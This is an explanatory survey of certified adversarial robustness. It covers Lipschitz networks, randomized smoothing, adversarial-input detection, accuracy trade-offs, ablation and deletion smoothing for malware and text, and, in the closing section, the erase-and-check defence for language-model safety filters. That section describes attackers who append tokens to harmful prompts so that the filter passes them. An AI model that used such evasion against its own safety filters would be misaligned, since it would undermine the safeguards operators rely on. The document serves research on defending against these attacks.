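Smoothing works well only if the original classifier is accurate on noisy inputs, so defenders usually train it on them. This also makes the original classifier smoother. In the same ResNet-110 comparison, training with noise of σ = 1 reduced the estimated slope near the data from 235 to 3.8. But the product of the layers' constants rose from about 23 billion to more than 100 billion, so a certificate based on it would still have been useless.

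### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Lipschitz networks have improved mainly by becoming larger. Most earlier ones had at most 32 million parameters. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained networks with one to two billion, and certified accuracy was still rising with size. Their certified accuracy on ImageNet at a Euclidean radius of 1 was up to 8 percentage points higher than that of previous Lipschitz networks. The paper also reports the best results for Lipschitz networks on CIFAR-10 and two other standard image datasets.

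Their design keeps every weight matrix orthogonal during training. It avoids attention, the mechanism at the core of most large models, because standard attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant. It combines information from neighbouring parts of an image by shifting some of the features by one position. Hu and colleagues proved that, among the simple convolutions usually used for this purpose, only shifts (with or without a change of sign) preserve length exactly.

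A Euclidean radius of 1 allows very different changes. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel scaled from 0 to 1, an attacker could either change a single colour value from 0 to 1 or change every value by about 0.0026, which is less than one step between the 256 brightness levels in a standard image file.

More training data also helps. Brau and colleagues report that adding generated images raised the certified accuracy of some Lipschitz networks by up to 8 points. In one study of CIFAR-10, each doubling of the training set added about 5 points.

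*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports much higher certified accuracy than earlier smoothing methods. The table gives results on CIFAR-10, with the radius measured as the sum of absolute changes (ℓ1). The figures for the two 2020 methods come from classifiers trained on noisy images.

| Method | ℓ1 radius 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace noise, 2020 | 60.4% | 38.8% | 16.3% | 7.1% |
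| Uniform noise, 2020 | 69.8% | 59.4% | 43.7% | 29.2% |
| Laplace-bridged, 2026 | 84.3% | 82.0% | 78.4% | 76.1% |

The 2026 method calculates the effect of the noise on a linear approximation of the network around each input, which makes certification nearly ten times faster. Unless the error of that approximation has a proven limit, the method's figures only estimate robustness and are weaker evidence than the earlier ones. They also can't be compared with results for Euclidean distance, because an ℓ1 certificate covers fewer perturbations than a Euclidean certificate with the same radius. A perturbation whose absolute changes sum to 1, for example, has a Euclidean length of at most 1.

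Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, used both kinds of certificate as baselines. Their results give a rough idea of how large certified radii are in Euclidean distance. SortNet, a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1, had a certified radius of at least 0.1 on 78% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images, but at least 0.5 on only 14%. Gaussian smoothing of a standard ImageNet network reached 0.5 on 49% of images and 1.0 on none. The smoothing figures depend heavily on the settings. This test used σ = 0.25 and 512 noisy copies, with which even a unanimous vote gives a radius of only about 0.55 if the accepted risk of error is 0.1%.

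### Detecting altered inputs to a trained classifier

Lipschitz margins can also help a defender refuse altered inputs rather than try to classify them correctly. An attacker limited to small changes can push an input only slightly past the decision boundary, so the altered inputs that fool the classifier have small margins.

Suppose an attacker changes an input's class from A to B. The original had a margin of M in favour of A, and the altered input has a margin of M′ in favour of B. The gap between the two scores has changed by at least M + M′, and a perturbation of Euclidean length ε can change it by at most √2·L·ε. Therefore

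M′ ≤ √2·L·ε − M

The defender never sees the original input, but M cannot be negative, so refusing every input with a margin of at most √2·L·ε catches every successful attack within the budget. With L = 1 and ε = 0.3, the cut-off is about 0.42.

On SortNet, this rule refused 31.5% of unaltered images at a budget of 0.3, compared with 59% for a rule that refuses images whose certified radius is below 0.3. The two rules are the same under the usual formula for the radius, M/(√2·L), so the improvement probably comes from a looser calculation of SortNet's radius and not from the new inequality.

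An already trained classifier usually has no useful bound on L. Zhang and colleagues estimate the slope near each incoming input by attacking it with up to ten gradient steps within the budget. With this estimate, the simpler of their two detectors reduces to refusing any input for which the attack changes the classifier's answer. This makes sense because the original version of a successfully altered input lies within the budget and belongs to a different class. A perfect search would therefore always find a change, but ten gradient steps may miss it.

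The table shows how this detector performed on three standard image networks that the researchers did not retrain.

| Classifier | Budget (Euclidean) | Successful attacks refused | Unaltered images refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 on CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 100% | 29.5% |
| VGG16 on CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 100% | 92.7% |
| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | 0.1 | 99.5% | 9.0% |
| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | 1.0 | 99.8% | 54.8% |
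| ViT-B/16 on ImageNet | 0.1 | 97.4% | 2.8% |
| ViT-B/16 on ImageNet | 1.0 | 98.0% | 25.0% |

Zhang and colleagues describe some of these refusals as formally certified, including refusals of about 76% of the attacks on VGG16 at a budget of 0.1. A refusal counts as certified if the estimated slope was at least as large as the inequality requires for that pair of original and altered images. Checking this requires the original image, which is available in an experiment but not in deployment, so a defender cannot tell which live inputs the certificate covers.

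The detector also refuses any unaltered image whose class the defender's attack can change, so the last column largely measures how fragile each classifier already was. Making the classifier smoother beforehand reduces these refusals. With VGG16 and a budget of 0.5, the second detector, which also uses a nearby point with a higher margin, refused 93.6% of unaltered images. Adversarial training of VGG16 lowered this to 32.2%, and the detector still caught at least 99% of attacks.

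## What does uniform smoothness cost, and where does it fail?

The smoothest possible detector gives every input the same score. No attack can change its decisions, but it detects nothing. A useful detector's score has to change somewhere, so a defender who wants more smoothness must give something up, which in practice has usually been accuracy. Researchers disagree about whether this loss is avoidable. Uniform smoothness also gives weak guarantees against dense changes to large inputs, can make a classifier ignore changes that matter, and works poorly when features have different units.

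### The limit set by the data

Suppose a malicious input and a harmless one are a distance D apart, and a detector gives them scores of m and −m. The score changes by 2m over that distance, so the Lipschitz constant L is at least 2m/D. The certified radius of both inputs is m/L, so it is at most D/2. Lowering L does not raise this limit, because it forces m down too. If two apps differ in a single yes-or-no feature and only one is malicious, D is 1, and no certificate can protect both apps against a change to even one feature.

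Randomized smoothing has the same limit. Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020) point out in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* that extremely wide noise makes the classifier almost constant. The noisy copies of any two inputs then look nearly alike, so both inputs get the same majority answer.

### Is the loss of accuracy avoidable?

Tsipras and colleagues built a model of data in which every accurate classifier is fragile. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) asked whether real images resemble it. They measured how close images of different classes come to each other in datasets including SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (some of ImageNet's classes). They defined the distance between two images as the largest difference in any one pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1.

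| Dataset | Distance between the closest training images of different classes | Usual attack budget ε | Distance divided by budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.737 | 0.1 | 7.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.031 | 6.8 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.031 | 3.0 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.005 | 36 |

To resist perturbations of size up to ε on every image, a classifier needs the classes to be more than 2ε apart. All four datasets meet this condition once a handful of duplicate or very noisy images are removed. The distance between test images and training images of other classes is slightly larger than the distance between training images of different classes. In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, the classes overlap because the weak features are normally distributed, and so can take any value, and the reliable feature is sometimes wrong.

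Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues then proved that separation is enough for a smooth and accurate classifier to exist. Suppose every malicious input is at least 2r from every harmless one, and take the score

f(x) = (distance from x to the nearest harmless input − distance from x to the nearest malicious input) / 2r

When x moves, each of the two distances changes by at most the length of the move, so f has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/r. On a malicious input, the second distance is zero and the first is at least 2r, so f is at least 1. On a harmless input, f is at most −1. The decision is therefore correct on every malicious or harmless input, and it cannot change within a distance of r from that input.

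This score uses the distance to every possible input of each class, but a defender has only a sample. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues acknowledge that measuring a sample cannot prove that all possible images are separated. The architecture of smooth networks is probably not the obstacle. Brau and colleagues cite a 2025 proof that networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can approximate any function with that constant on a bounded set of inputs. The proof covers networks that add a layer's input to its output, and functions with a single output, which is enough for a detector.

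In practice, trained networks fall well short of the theorem. The table shows results on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.031. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training with an explicit weight on local smoothness. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training. The slope is an estimate of how fast the scores change near test images.

| Training | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy under attack, test images | Accuracy under attack, training images | Slope |
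|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 426 |
| Adversarial | 83.5% | 43.5% | 93.5% | 26 |
| TRADES | 84.5% | 48.6% | 91.2% | 13 |
| TRADES with dropout | 84.7% | 52.3% | 78.8% | 8 |

Enforcing smoothness lowered ordinary accuracy by nine or ten points. However, the adversarially trained network resisted the attack on 93.5% of its training images, so it had learned a function that was smooth and accurate on those images but did not carry over to new ones. On MNIST, adversarial training did not lower accuracy. On SVHN, dropout recovered most of the loss for one robust method, raising its accuracy from 92.4% to 95.2%, compared with 96.7% for ordinary training with dropout. The attack took only ten gradient steps, so a stronger one might lower all the robustness figures.

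Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, similarly argue that researchers "struggle to learn robust classifiers that generalize well" and that the amount of training data matters a great deal. On CIFAR-10, they measured a gain of about five points of certified accuracy per doubling of the data. At that rate, a gain of 20 points would take 16 times as many images.

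Training with more data and far more computation has narrowed the gap. According to Brau and colleagues, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model that kept 74% accuracy under attack took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train. The researchers who trained it predicted that robust accuracy would level off at around 90%, and that reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times as many. The theorem shows that the trade-off is avoidable in principle for separated data, but nobody has a practical way to avoid it on CIFAR-10.

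### Smooth models may have to be larger

Fitting n training examples generally takes about n adjustable parameters. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that fitting them smoothly can take far more. If each example has d input values and the model has p parameters, the Lipschitz constant must be at least of the order of

√(nd/p)

This omits logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on how closely the model fits the data. A model with n parameters then has a constant of at least about √d, which is 55 for a CIFAR-10 image. Keeping the constant fixed as d grows takes about nd parameters. The law rests on three assumptions:

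- The parameters are not astronomically large, and a small change to them changes the model's output only slightly.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any smooth function takes nearly the same value on almost all of them. This holds for Gaussian data and for points spread evenly over a sphere, and the law also covers mixtures of such distributions.
- The labels contain noise, and the model's training error is below the level of that noise.

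The proof starts with a single function f and random labels of +1 and −1. If f has Lipschitz constant L, isoperimetry limits at least one of two shares to about exp(−d/L²): the share of inputs where f is near +1, or the share where it is near −1. The probability that f fits n independent examples is therefore at most about exp(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) noticeably different functions. Unless p is at least about nd/L², almost certainly none of them fits. Rearranging this condition gives the law that L must be at least about √(nd/p).

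Bubeck and Sellke also show that the requirement is nearly exact, because a model can store every training example using n(d + 1) numbers and place a smooth bump of the right height at each one.

They compared the law with earlier experiments on MNIST, a comparison they called highly speculative. Digits vary in far fewer ways than their 784 pixels allow, so they used an effective dimension of between 15 and 150. With that dimension, the law requires one to ten million parameters. In the experiments, accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to 90% at 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at three million. For ImageNet, they estimated that 10 to 100 billion parameters would be needed, while robustly trained networks at the time had at most about a billion. Hu and colleagues' 2026 finding that certified accuracy was still rising at one to two billion parameters is consistent with this estimate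 but does not test it.

A defender can avoid the law by stopping training before the model fits the noise. The law may also be weaker for real data, which need not satisfy isoperimetry. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) proves a bound of order √(n/p) for any data within a bounded region, without the original law's factor d. Its other bound, n^(1/d), does not depend on the number of parameters, but for 50,000 images of 3,072 values it is about 1.004, which hardly constrains anything.

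*A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) proves the original bound under a weaker condition that allows extreme inputs to be more common. The result applies only if the model's complexity, roughly its parameter count times a logarithmic factor, is at most 61n. For much larger models, the bound falls to about n√d/p. On such data, the law guarantees only that keeping the Lipschitz constant fixed requires about n√d parameters, which for CIFAR-10 is 55n instead of 3,072n.

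*Does Order Matter* (2026) reports an extension of the law from squared error to common classification losses. The law gives a minimum model size, but no method for achieving smoothness. Peter cites a 2023 analysis of one simple type of model that stays fragile no matter how many parameters it has. A lack of parameters probably does not explain the CIFAR-10 losses, since those networks were already robust on most of their training images.

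### Dense changes to large inputs

A Euclidean certificate gives a much smaller guarantee against an attacker who changes every value. If each of d values moves by ε, the perturbation's Euclidean length is ε√d, so a certified radius of r covers changes of up to r/√d per value. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a radius of 0.5 covers changes of only about 2.3/255 per value (0.5/55.4). Researchers commonly test changes of 8/255.

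The table shows what Gaussian smoothing needs to guarantee robustness to perturbations of up to 8/255 if the classifier assigns 90% of the noisy copies to the top class and 10% to the runner-up.

| Image | Guarantee per value from a radius of 0.5 | Radius needed for 8/255 | Standard deviation of the noise needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 pixels, colour | 2.3/255 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 224 × 224 pixels, colour | 0.33/255 | 12.2 | 9.5 |

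The values themselves run only from 0 to 1, so this much noise would drown the image.

*Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) shows that changing the type of noise does not stop the guarantee per value from shrinking as the number of values d grows, when each value receives independent noise from the same distribution. If a classifier looks only at the sum of all d values, noise with standard deviation σ on each value adds noise with standard deviation σ√d to the sum, while an attacker who moves every value by ε shifts the sum by εd. The shift equals the standard deviation of the noise when ε is σ/√d, so a certificate that has to hold for every classifier cannot go far beyond that. Among Gaussian, Laplace and similar noise, none improves on Gaussian by more than a constant factor. Uniform noise is worse, because its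 guarantee per value shrinks in proportion to 1/d.

*Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) extended the limit to every distribution of added noise. Guaranteeing robustness to a fixed change per value for all classifiers requires noise whose variance grows in proportion to d on at least 99% of the values. The guarantee obtained by dividing the Euclidean radius by √d is therefore close to the best that smoothing can give.

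Yang, Duan and colleagues let the defender choose a different noise distribution for every input and still found that the guarantee per value shrinks as 1/√d. They assumed only that some classifier can still tell distant inputs apart after smoothing. They also proved that the certified Euclidean radius cannot grow with d.

All these results concern certificates that work for any classifier and use only the shares of the vote. They do not apply to adversarial training, networks with bounded layers, or smoothing methods that collect more information. In *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing*, for example, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022) also sample the classifier's answers under a second noise distribution. They prove that, under what they call mild assumptions, this can certify a Euclidean radius that grows as √d, so the guarantee per value does not shrink as d grows.

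*Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) instead applies the noise in spaces with fewer dimensions. It starts from a bound on the certified Euclidean radius of 5/√d times the radius of a ball that contains a certain share of the noise. With Gaussian noise of a fixed σ per value, this bound stays near 5σ for images of any size, because the ball's radius grows as σ√d and cancels the factor 1/√d.

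*Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations* (Dai and Gifford, 2021) proves a limit on the robustness of every image classifier, smoothed or not, for any class that contains at most half of all possible images. For colour images of 224 by 224 pixels with 256 brightness levels, the paper's formula implies that fewer than 1% of the images in such a class keep their label under every change with a Euclidean length of up to about 6.3. Current certificates for such images reach a radius of about 1, so the limit leaves room for improvement. The limit also counts every possible image in the class equally, including those that look nothing like photographs. Dai and Gifford point out that it applies to human vision too, because a person labelling images on a screen is also a classifier. Changes of this size can therefore alter what people see in an image, and a classifier that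 ignored all of them would mislabel some images.

### Ignoring changes that matter

Excessive invariance occurs when a perturbation changes an input's true class but not the classifier's answer, the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example. Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated this failure in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020). They altered MNIST digits by amounts within the budgets that robust models were trained or certified to withstand, then asked people to label the results. The people's labels differed from the answers of both adversarially trained and certified models. The certificates were valid because the models' answers did not change, but those answers were now wrong.

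*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) found that training MNIST models to resist ordinary adversarial examples made them less robust to this kind of change. Some of the unchanged predictions scored as successes in a standard robustness test may therefore be errors.

The distances in the earlier table show that a budget can be too large. The two closest MNIST training images from different classes are 0.737 apart, so an image halfway between them differs from each by at most 0.369 per pixel. No model can be certified at 0.4 around both, because it would have to give the halfway image two different labels. The usual budget of 0.1 avoids this conflict. But distances between existing images don't show how large a budget is safe, because a person may see a different digit long before the altered image gets close to any existing image of that digit.

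The same failure can affect a phishing detector. Two emails may differ only in their link, which leads to a bank's real site in one and to an imitation in the other. A detector that ignores every change to a single feature must treat them alike.

Defenders can reply that a smaller radius reduces the problem and that classifiers for complex images are not yet robust enough to show it clearly. Tramèr and colleagues agree about current classifiers but expect the trade-off to appear as robustness improves. A certificate cannot reveal the problem because it proves only that a decision is stable.

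### One radius for features with different units

Every value in an image measures brightness on the same scale, but a malware detector may combine a file's size in bytes with yes-or-no features. In raw units, a certified radius of 0.5 doesn't cover adding even one byte to the file or changing any yes-or-no feature.

The usual fix is to divide each feature by its standard deviation. A radius of r then allows each feature to change by up to r standard deviations. This solves the problem of units, because measuring size in megabytes instead of bytes divides both the change and the standard deviation by a million. The next table shows how large three changes become after rescaling, with invented figures for the file size.

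| Change | Raw size | Standard deviation | Rescaled size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a million bytes of padding | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 0.5 |
| Adding a permission that half of apps request | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Adding a permission that 1% of apps request | 1 | 0.1 | 10 |

An attacker may be able to add either permission with the same effort, but adding the rare one now counts as a change five times as large. A standard deviation measures how much a feature varies among existing files, which may have little to do with how easily an attacker can alter it.

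The defender must also state the certificate in rescaled units. Suppose a network has a Lipschitz constant of 1 on two features that have been divided by their standard deviations, 1,000 and 0.1. Dividing by 0.1 multiplies a change by 10, so the constant on the raw features is at most 10, by the rule Luo and colleagues give for functions applied one after another. For an input with a score of 1, that constant certifies a raw radius of 0.1. The rescaled certificate allows the first feature alone to change by up to 1,000, which is 10,000 times as much.

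Rescaling cannot account for the direction of a change, because a norm assigns the same size to adding a feature and removing it. It also cannot make the distance between two numbers meaningful when the numbers are only labels. Network ports 443 and 444 are consecutive, but programs may use them for unrelated purposes.

Defenders can replace the norm with a distance that suits the data. Brau and colleagues note that Lipschitz certificates work with any distance for which the Lipschitz constant can be bounded, and describe a 2025 method for text that certifies a number of edits instead of a Euclidean radius. For a detector, the natural choice is to scale each feature by how hard it is for an attacker to change, much as Erdemir and colleagues do when setting perturbation budgets for training. A uniform bound on the rescaled features then places a separate limit on each original feature. Setting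 those limits requires knowledge of attackers, which uniform smoothness was supposed to make unnecessary.

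## Can smoothing protect against changes to a few features, words or bytes?

Smoothing can protect against sparse changes if the defender measures distance by the number of features, words or bytes that change. Researchers have built certified classifiers this way for images, malware files, text and language model prompts. The proofs hold whatever the attacker puts in the altered positions. For malware, however, they cover changes to at most several hundred bytes, while the most effective attacks change thousands or millions.

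### Where the two strategies meet

If the distance between two inputs is the number of features in which they differ, capping every feature's influence at the same limit is equivalent to enforcing uniform smoothness. If a detector has Lipschitz constant c in this distance, changing one feature moves the score by at most c, whatever the feature's new value. This is the stability property of Chen, Liao and colleagues, applied to every feature with the same limit. Conversely, if changing any one feature moves the score by at most c, changing m features moves it by at most mc, because the changes can be made one at a time.

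Sec-SVM's weight limits cap how much changing one feature can change the score, because the detector's features can only be 0 or 1. A linear detector whose features can take any value has no such cap, because an attacker can change one feature enough to produce any score. The defender then has to limit the effect of extreme values as well as the weights.

### Hiding most of the features

Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, showed how to make any classifier smooth in this distance. Gaussian smoothing adds noise to every feature, but randomized ablation hides most features completely:

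1. Choose k of the input's d features at random and replace all the others with a marker that means "unknown".
2. Classify the result with a base classifier trained on such copies.
3. Repeat this thousands of times and return the most common answer.

Suppose an attacker alters ρ features. Whenever the random choice leaves out all of them, the copy of the altered input is identical to the copy of the original, so the base classifier gives the same answer. The attack can therefore change a class's share of the votes by at most the share of copies that include an altered feature:

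Δ = 1 − C(d − ρ, k) / C(d, k)

Here C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from d. If a class wins more than 0.5 + Δ of the votes, it keeps its majority after any such attack.

Suppose an input has 100 features, each copy keeps 10 of them, and an attacker alters 2. A copy leaves out both altered features with probability 90/100 × 89/99, or about 0.81, so the attacker can influence only the other 19% of copies. In a two-class task, the majority prediction is therefore certified if more than about 69% of copies vote for it.

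| Features altered | Majority needed, 10 features kept | Majority needed, 5 features kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 55% |
| 2 | 69% | 60% |
| 5 | 92% | 73% |
| 6 | 98% | 77% |
| 10 | No certificate possible | 92% |

Keeping fewer features makes the certificates larger but gives the base classifier less to work with.

Each feature appears in a fraction k/d of the copies, so changing one feature can change at most that fraction of the votes, or 10% in the example. Ablation therefore caps each feature's influence, for neural networks as well as linear detectors. The cap is the same for every feature, conserved or not, as were Sec-SVM's limits in the Android experiments.

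Levine and Feizi tested the method on three sets of images, using 10,000 copies to certify each image. In the medians below, misclassified images count as having no certificate.

| Dataset | Pixels kept | Accuracy | Accuracy of an ordinary network | Median certified pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 45 of 784 | 96.7% | 99.1% | 8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 75 of 1,024 | 78.3% | 93.0% | 7 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 of 50,176 | 61.0% | 76.2% | 16 |

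The "unknown" marker matters because it lets the base classifier distinguish genuine pixels from hidden ones. A method published at about the same time replaced the hidden pixels with random values, and its median certificate was 4 pixels on MNIST and a single colour value of one pixel on ImageNet.

In a simulated attack on MNIST, the attacker had to change a median of 31 pixels to defeat the ablation classifier, compared with 9 for an ordinary network. For a network adversarially trained against small changes to every pixel, the median was only 4. Training for smoothness against dense changes may have made that network easier to fool with sparse ones, as expected if defending against one kind of attacker conflicts with defending against the other. The ablation result comes from a test on 275 images. The attack also used only the classifiers' outputs, so a stronger one might need to change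 fewer than 31 pixels.

### Deleting bytes from malware

Counting altered positions works poorly for files, because a malware author who inserts one byte at the start shifts every later byte and changes almost every position. Edit distance avoids this by counting the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into another.

*RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) adapts smoothing to edit distance. It deletes each byte of a file with probability p, classifies what is left, and takes a vote over many such copies. Deletion alone also protects against insertions and substitutions, because the original and altered files become identical whenever the random deletions remove every byte that differs between them. With r edits, the winning class's share of the vote falls by at most 1 − pʳ.

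The certificate again requires the share of votes to stay above half. When p is 99.5%, a guarantee against 128 edits requires about 97.4% of the votes. Even a unanimous vote certifies no more than 138 edits.

Huang and colleagues applied the method to MalConv, a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes. They set the detectors to flag about 0.5% of harmless files.

| Dataset | Bytes deleted | Accuracy | Median certified edits |
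|---|---|---|---|
| Sleipnir2 | None | 98.9% | – |
| Sleipnir2 | 99% | 98.1% | 68 |
| Sleipnir2 | 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 |
| Sleipnir2 | 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 |
| VTFeed | None | 98.9% | – |
| VTFeed | 97% | 92.1% | 22 |
| VTFeed | 99% | 86.9% | 68 |

With 99.5% deletion, the detector classified 91% of the Sleipnir2 files correctly with a certificate covering at least 128 edits. It lost much more accuracy on VTFeed, whose files came from the live feed of VirusTotal, a commercial service that scans files with many antivirus products. Sleipnir2 may be the easier test because all its harmless files came from one virtual machine with a few hundred software packages installed.

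Surprisingly, a detector can work with one byte in 200. Huang and colleagues suggest that the evidence of malice may recur throughout a file, or that the network may use signals that survive deletion, such as file size and the frequency of each byte value. If the second explanation is right, the detector depends partly on features that an attacker can easily change by adding content.

The defender can also make malware detections harder to overturn by lowering the share of votes needed to flag a file. If 5% of the copies are enough, an attacker has to push the share below 5% instead of below 50%. The researchers made the base classifier stricter to keep false alarms at 0.5%. The median certificate for malware then rose from 137 to 578 edits, and the share of malware missed stayed near 7%. The median for harmless files fell to 10, which matters little because attackers seldom want a harmless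 file flagged.

The method is slow. It classified 1,000 copies of each file to reach a decision and another 4,000 to certify it. Certifying about 13,900 Sleipnir2 files with 95% deletion took 65 hours of machine time, or 17 seconds per file, while the ordinary detector processed the whole set in five minutes. Poor optimization accounts for part of the time, since making the copies took far longer than classifying them.

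### How the certificates compare with real attacks

Huang and colleagues measured the size of five published attacks and tested them against the ordinary detector and a smoothed one with 97% deletion. The table gives the share of malicious files that evaded each detector, first for Sleipnir2 and then for VTFeed.

| What the attack changes | Median edits | Ordinary detector | Smoothed detector |
|---|---|---|---|
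| Fields in the file header | 17 bytes | 0.6% / 1.0% | 0% / 0% |
| An obsolete part of the header | 58 bytes | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| The location of blocks of code | 17.2 KB | 73.8% / 94.1% | 56.7% / 74.5% |
| Unused space in the file | 34.7 KB | 57.9% / 96.0% | 85.3% / 43.9% |
| Sections added from harmless files | 2.1 MB | 99.2% / 76.2% | 54.1% / 100% |

At 99.5% deletion, the certificates are large enough to cover the two header attacks, but those attacks almost never fooled even the ordinary detector. The three effective attacks make over a hundred times as many edits as the median certificate covers. Smoothing reduced their success in some cases and increased it in others, so it did not protect reliably outside the certified range.

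A guarantee of 128 bytes may still be useful. Huang and colleagues ran a set of detection rules for YARA, a tool widely used by malware analysts, and found that in 83% of the matches, fewer than 128 bytes triggered the rule. An attacker could probably evade most of those rules with a change that small.

The larger problem is that edit distance poorly measures the effort some attacks take. Appending two megabytes counts as two million edits, although a program can do it in an instant. A monotonic detector with the right features withstands any amount of added content, but it has no guarantee against the substitutions that RS-Del covers. One partial remedy is to delete and count whole machine instructions instead of bytes. At a 99.5% deletion rate, this gave a median certificate of 137 instructions, each of which may be several bytes long, with 96.8% accuracy.

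Certificates for incoming files are also easy to misread. *Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of certified defences, points out that a certificate assumes nobody has already attacked the input. If altered malware has crossed the decision boundary by a wide margin, the detector will call it harmless and certify that answer. The guarantee is useful for the original file, because if the detector flags that file with a certificate of 137 edits, it will also flag every version within 137 edits.

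### Certified text classifiers

*CERT-ED* (2024) applies the same deletion method to text, removing tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of bytes. A single deletion rate suits some texts better than others, because deleting 90% of the tokens leaves about 50 in a 500-token text but only about 2 in a 20-token text.

*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) therefore raises the deletion rate with the length of the text. For a text of n tokens, the rate is 1 − k/n, which leaves about k tokens on average, but short texts have a minimum rate. An attacker who adds or removes tokens also changes the deletion rate, so the method needs a new proof. It calculates the worst vote for every combination of insertions, deletions and substitutions within the budget.

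They tested it on spam, unreliable news, and restaurant and film reviews. The average certified distance was more than 50% higher than with fixed-rate methods, and accuracy on unaltered text was at most two percentage points lower. The median number of altered texts covered by a certificate grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. An increase of that size can mean only about five more edits, because with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a text of a few hundred tokens, each further edit multiplies the number of possible texts by several million.

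A different approach bounds the Lipschitz constant directly and needs no voting. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) explains that the usual definition requires inputs that are lists of numbers, so it does not apply to text. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, replaced the usual norm with edit distance, counted in characters. The certified radius is still the margin divided by the constant, rounded down to a whole number of edits.

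As with images, multiplying the layers' constants gives a constant for the whole network. This requires a distance that also works between layers, where the text has become a sequence of vectors. Inserting or deleting a vector counts as the length of that vector, and a substitution counts as the length of the difference between the old and new vectors. In a convolutional layer, which slides a window along the text, one character can affect every window that contains it. The layer's constant is therefore the sum of the sizes of the weight matrices for each position in the window. Dividing each layer's output by its constant keeps the whole network's constant at 1 or below.

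The table shows how many texts the network classified correctly and how many of those answers stayed correct after one or two character edits. The researchers could find the exact figure for one edit by trying every possible edit.

| Task | No attack | One edit, exact | One edit, certified | Two edits, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG-News) | 74.8% | 62.1% | 38.8% | 13.9% |
| Film review sentences (SST-2) | 69.7% | 45.2% | 18.7% | 1.8% |
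| Film reviews (IMDB) | 74.6% | 67.4% | 31.4% | 5.9% |
| Fake news | 98.0% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 75.3% |

The certificates miss much of the network's real robustness on the first three tasks, but they take only about 0.01 seconds per news item, compared with 29 seconds to try every single edit. The fake-news result is the strongest, though the test used only 50 articles.

Smoothness also lowered accuracy a lot. On a validation set of film review sentences, the smooth networks reached 63–67% accuracy, while ordinarily trained networks of the same kind reached 86–89% but gave no certified answers. Abad Rocamora and colleagues add that their method does not cover transformers, the architecture of most modern language models. Attention layers are one obstacle, and another is that nobody has a bound for the tokenizer, which groups characters before the model processes them.

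Both approaches can also make a classifier excessively invariant, because changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning, as in "He likes cats" and "He hates cats". In *AdaptDel*, Huang and colleagues acknowledge that edit distance only approximates similarity of meaning.

### Certified filters for harmful prompts

Companies use filters to stop harmful requests from reaching a language model, but an attacker may add text to a request so that the filter passes it. In *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) proposed a defence called erase-and-check, which runs the filter on the prompt and on shortened versions of it, and blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of them.

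Suppose an attacker can add up to d tokens to the end of a harmful request. The defence removes the last token, then the last two, and so on up to d, and runs the filter on each shortened version. One of these versions must be the original request, so if the filter would have caught that request, the defence catches the altered prompt. The certified detection rate is therefore at least the filter's detection rate on unaltered harmful prompts, and measuring it requires no attack.

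One filter, Llama 2, a general language model instructed to judge prompts, caught 92% of 520 harmful prompts. The other, DistilBERT, a much smaller model trained for the task, caught all 120 harmful prompts in its test set. With only 120 prompts, its true miss rate could still be about 2.5%. Its training and test prompts also came from the same collection.

This guarantee is stronger than a majority vote could give, because one flagged version is enough to flag the whole prompt. Kumar and colleagues proved that a majority vote over the same shortened prompts could certify against at most d/2 added tokens. As with a monotonic detector, added text cannot cancel an alarm, but here that protection only holds for up to d added tokens.

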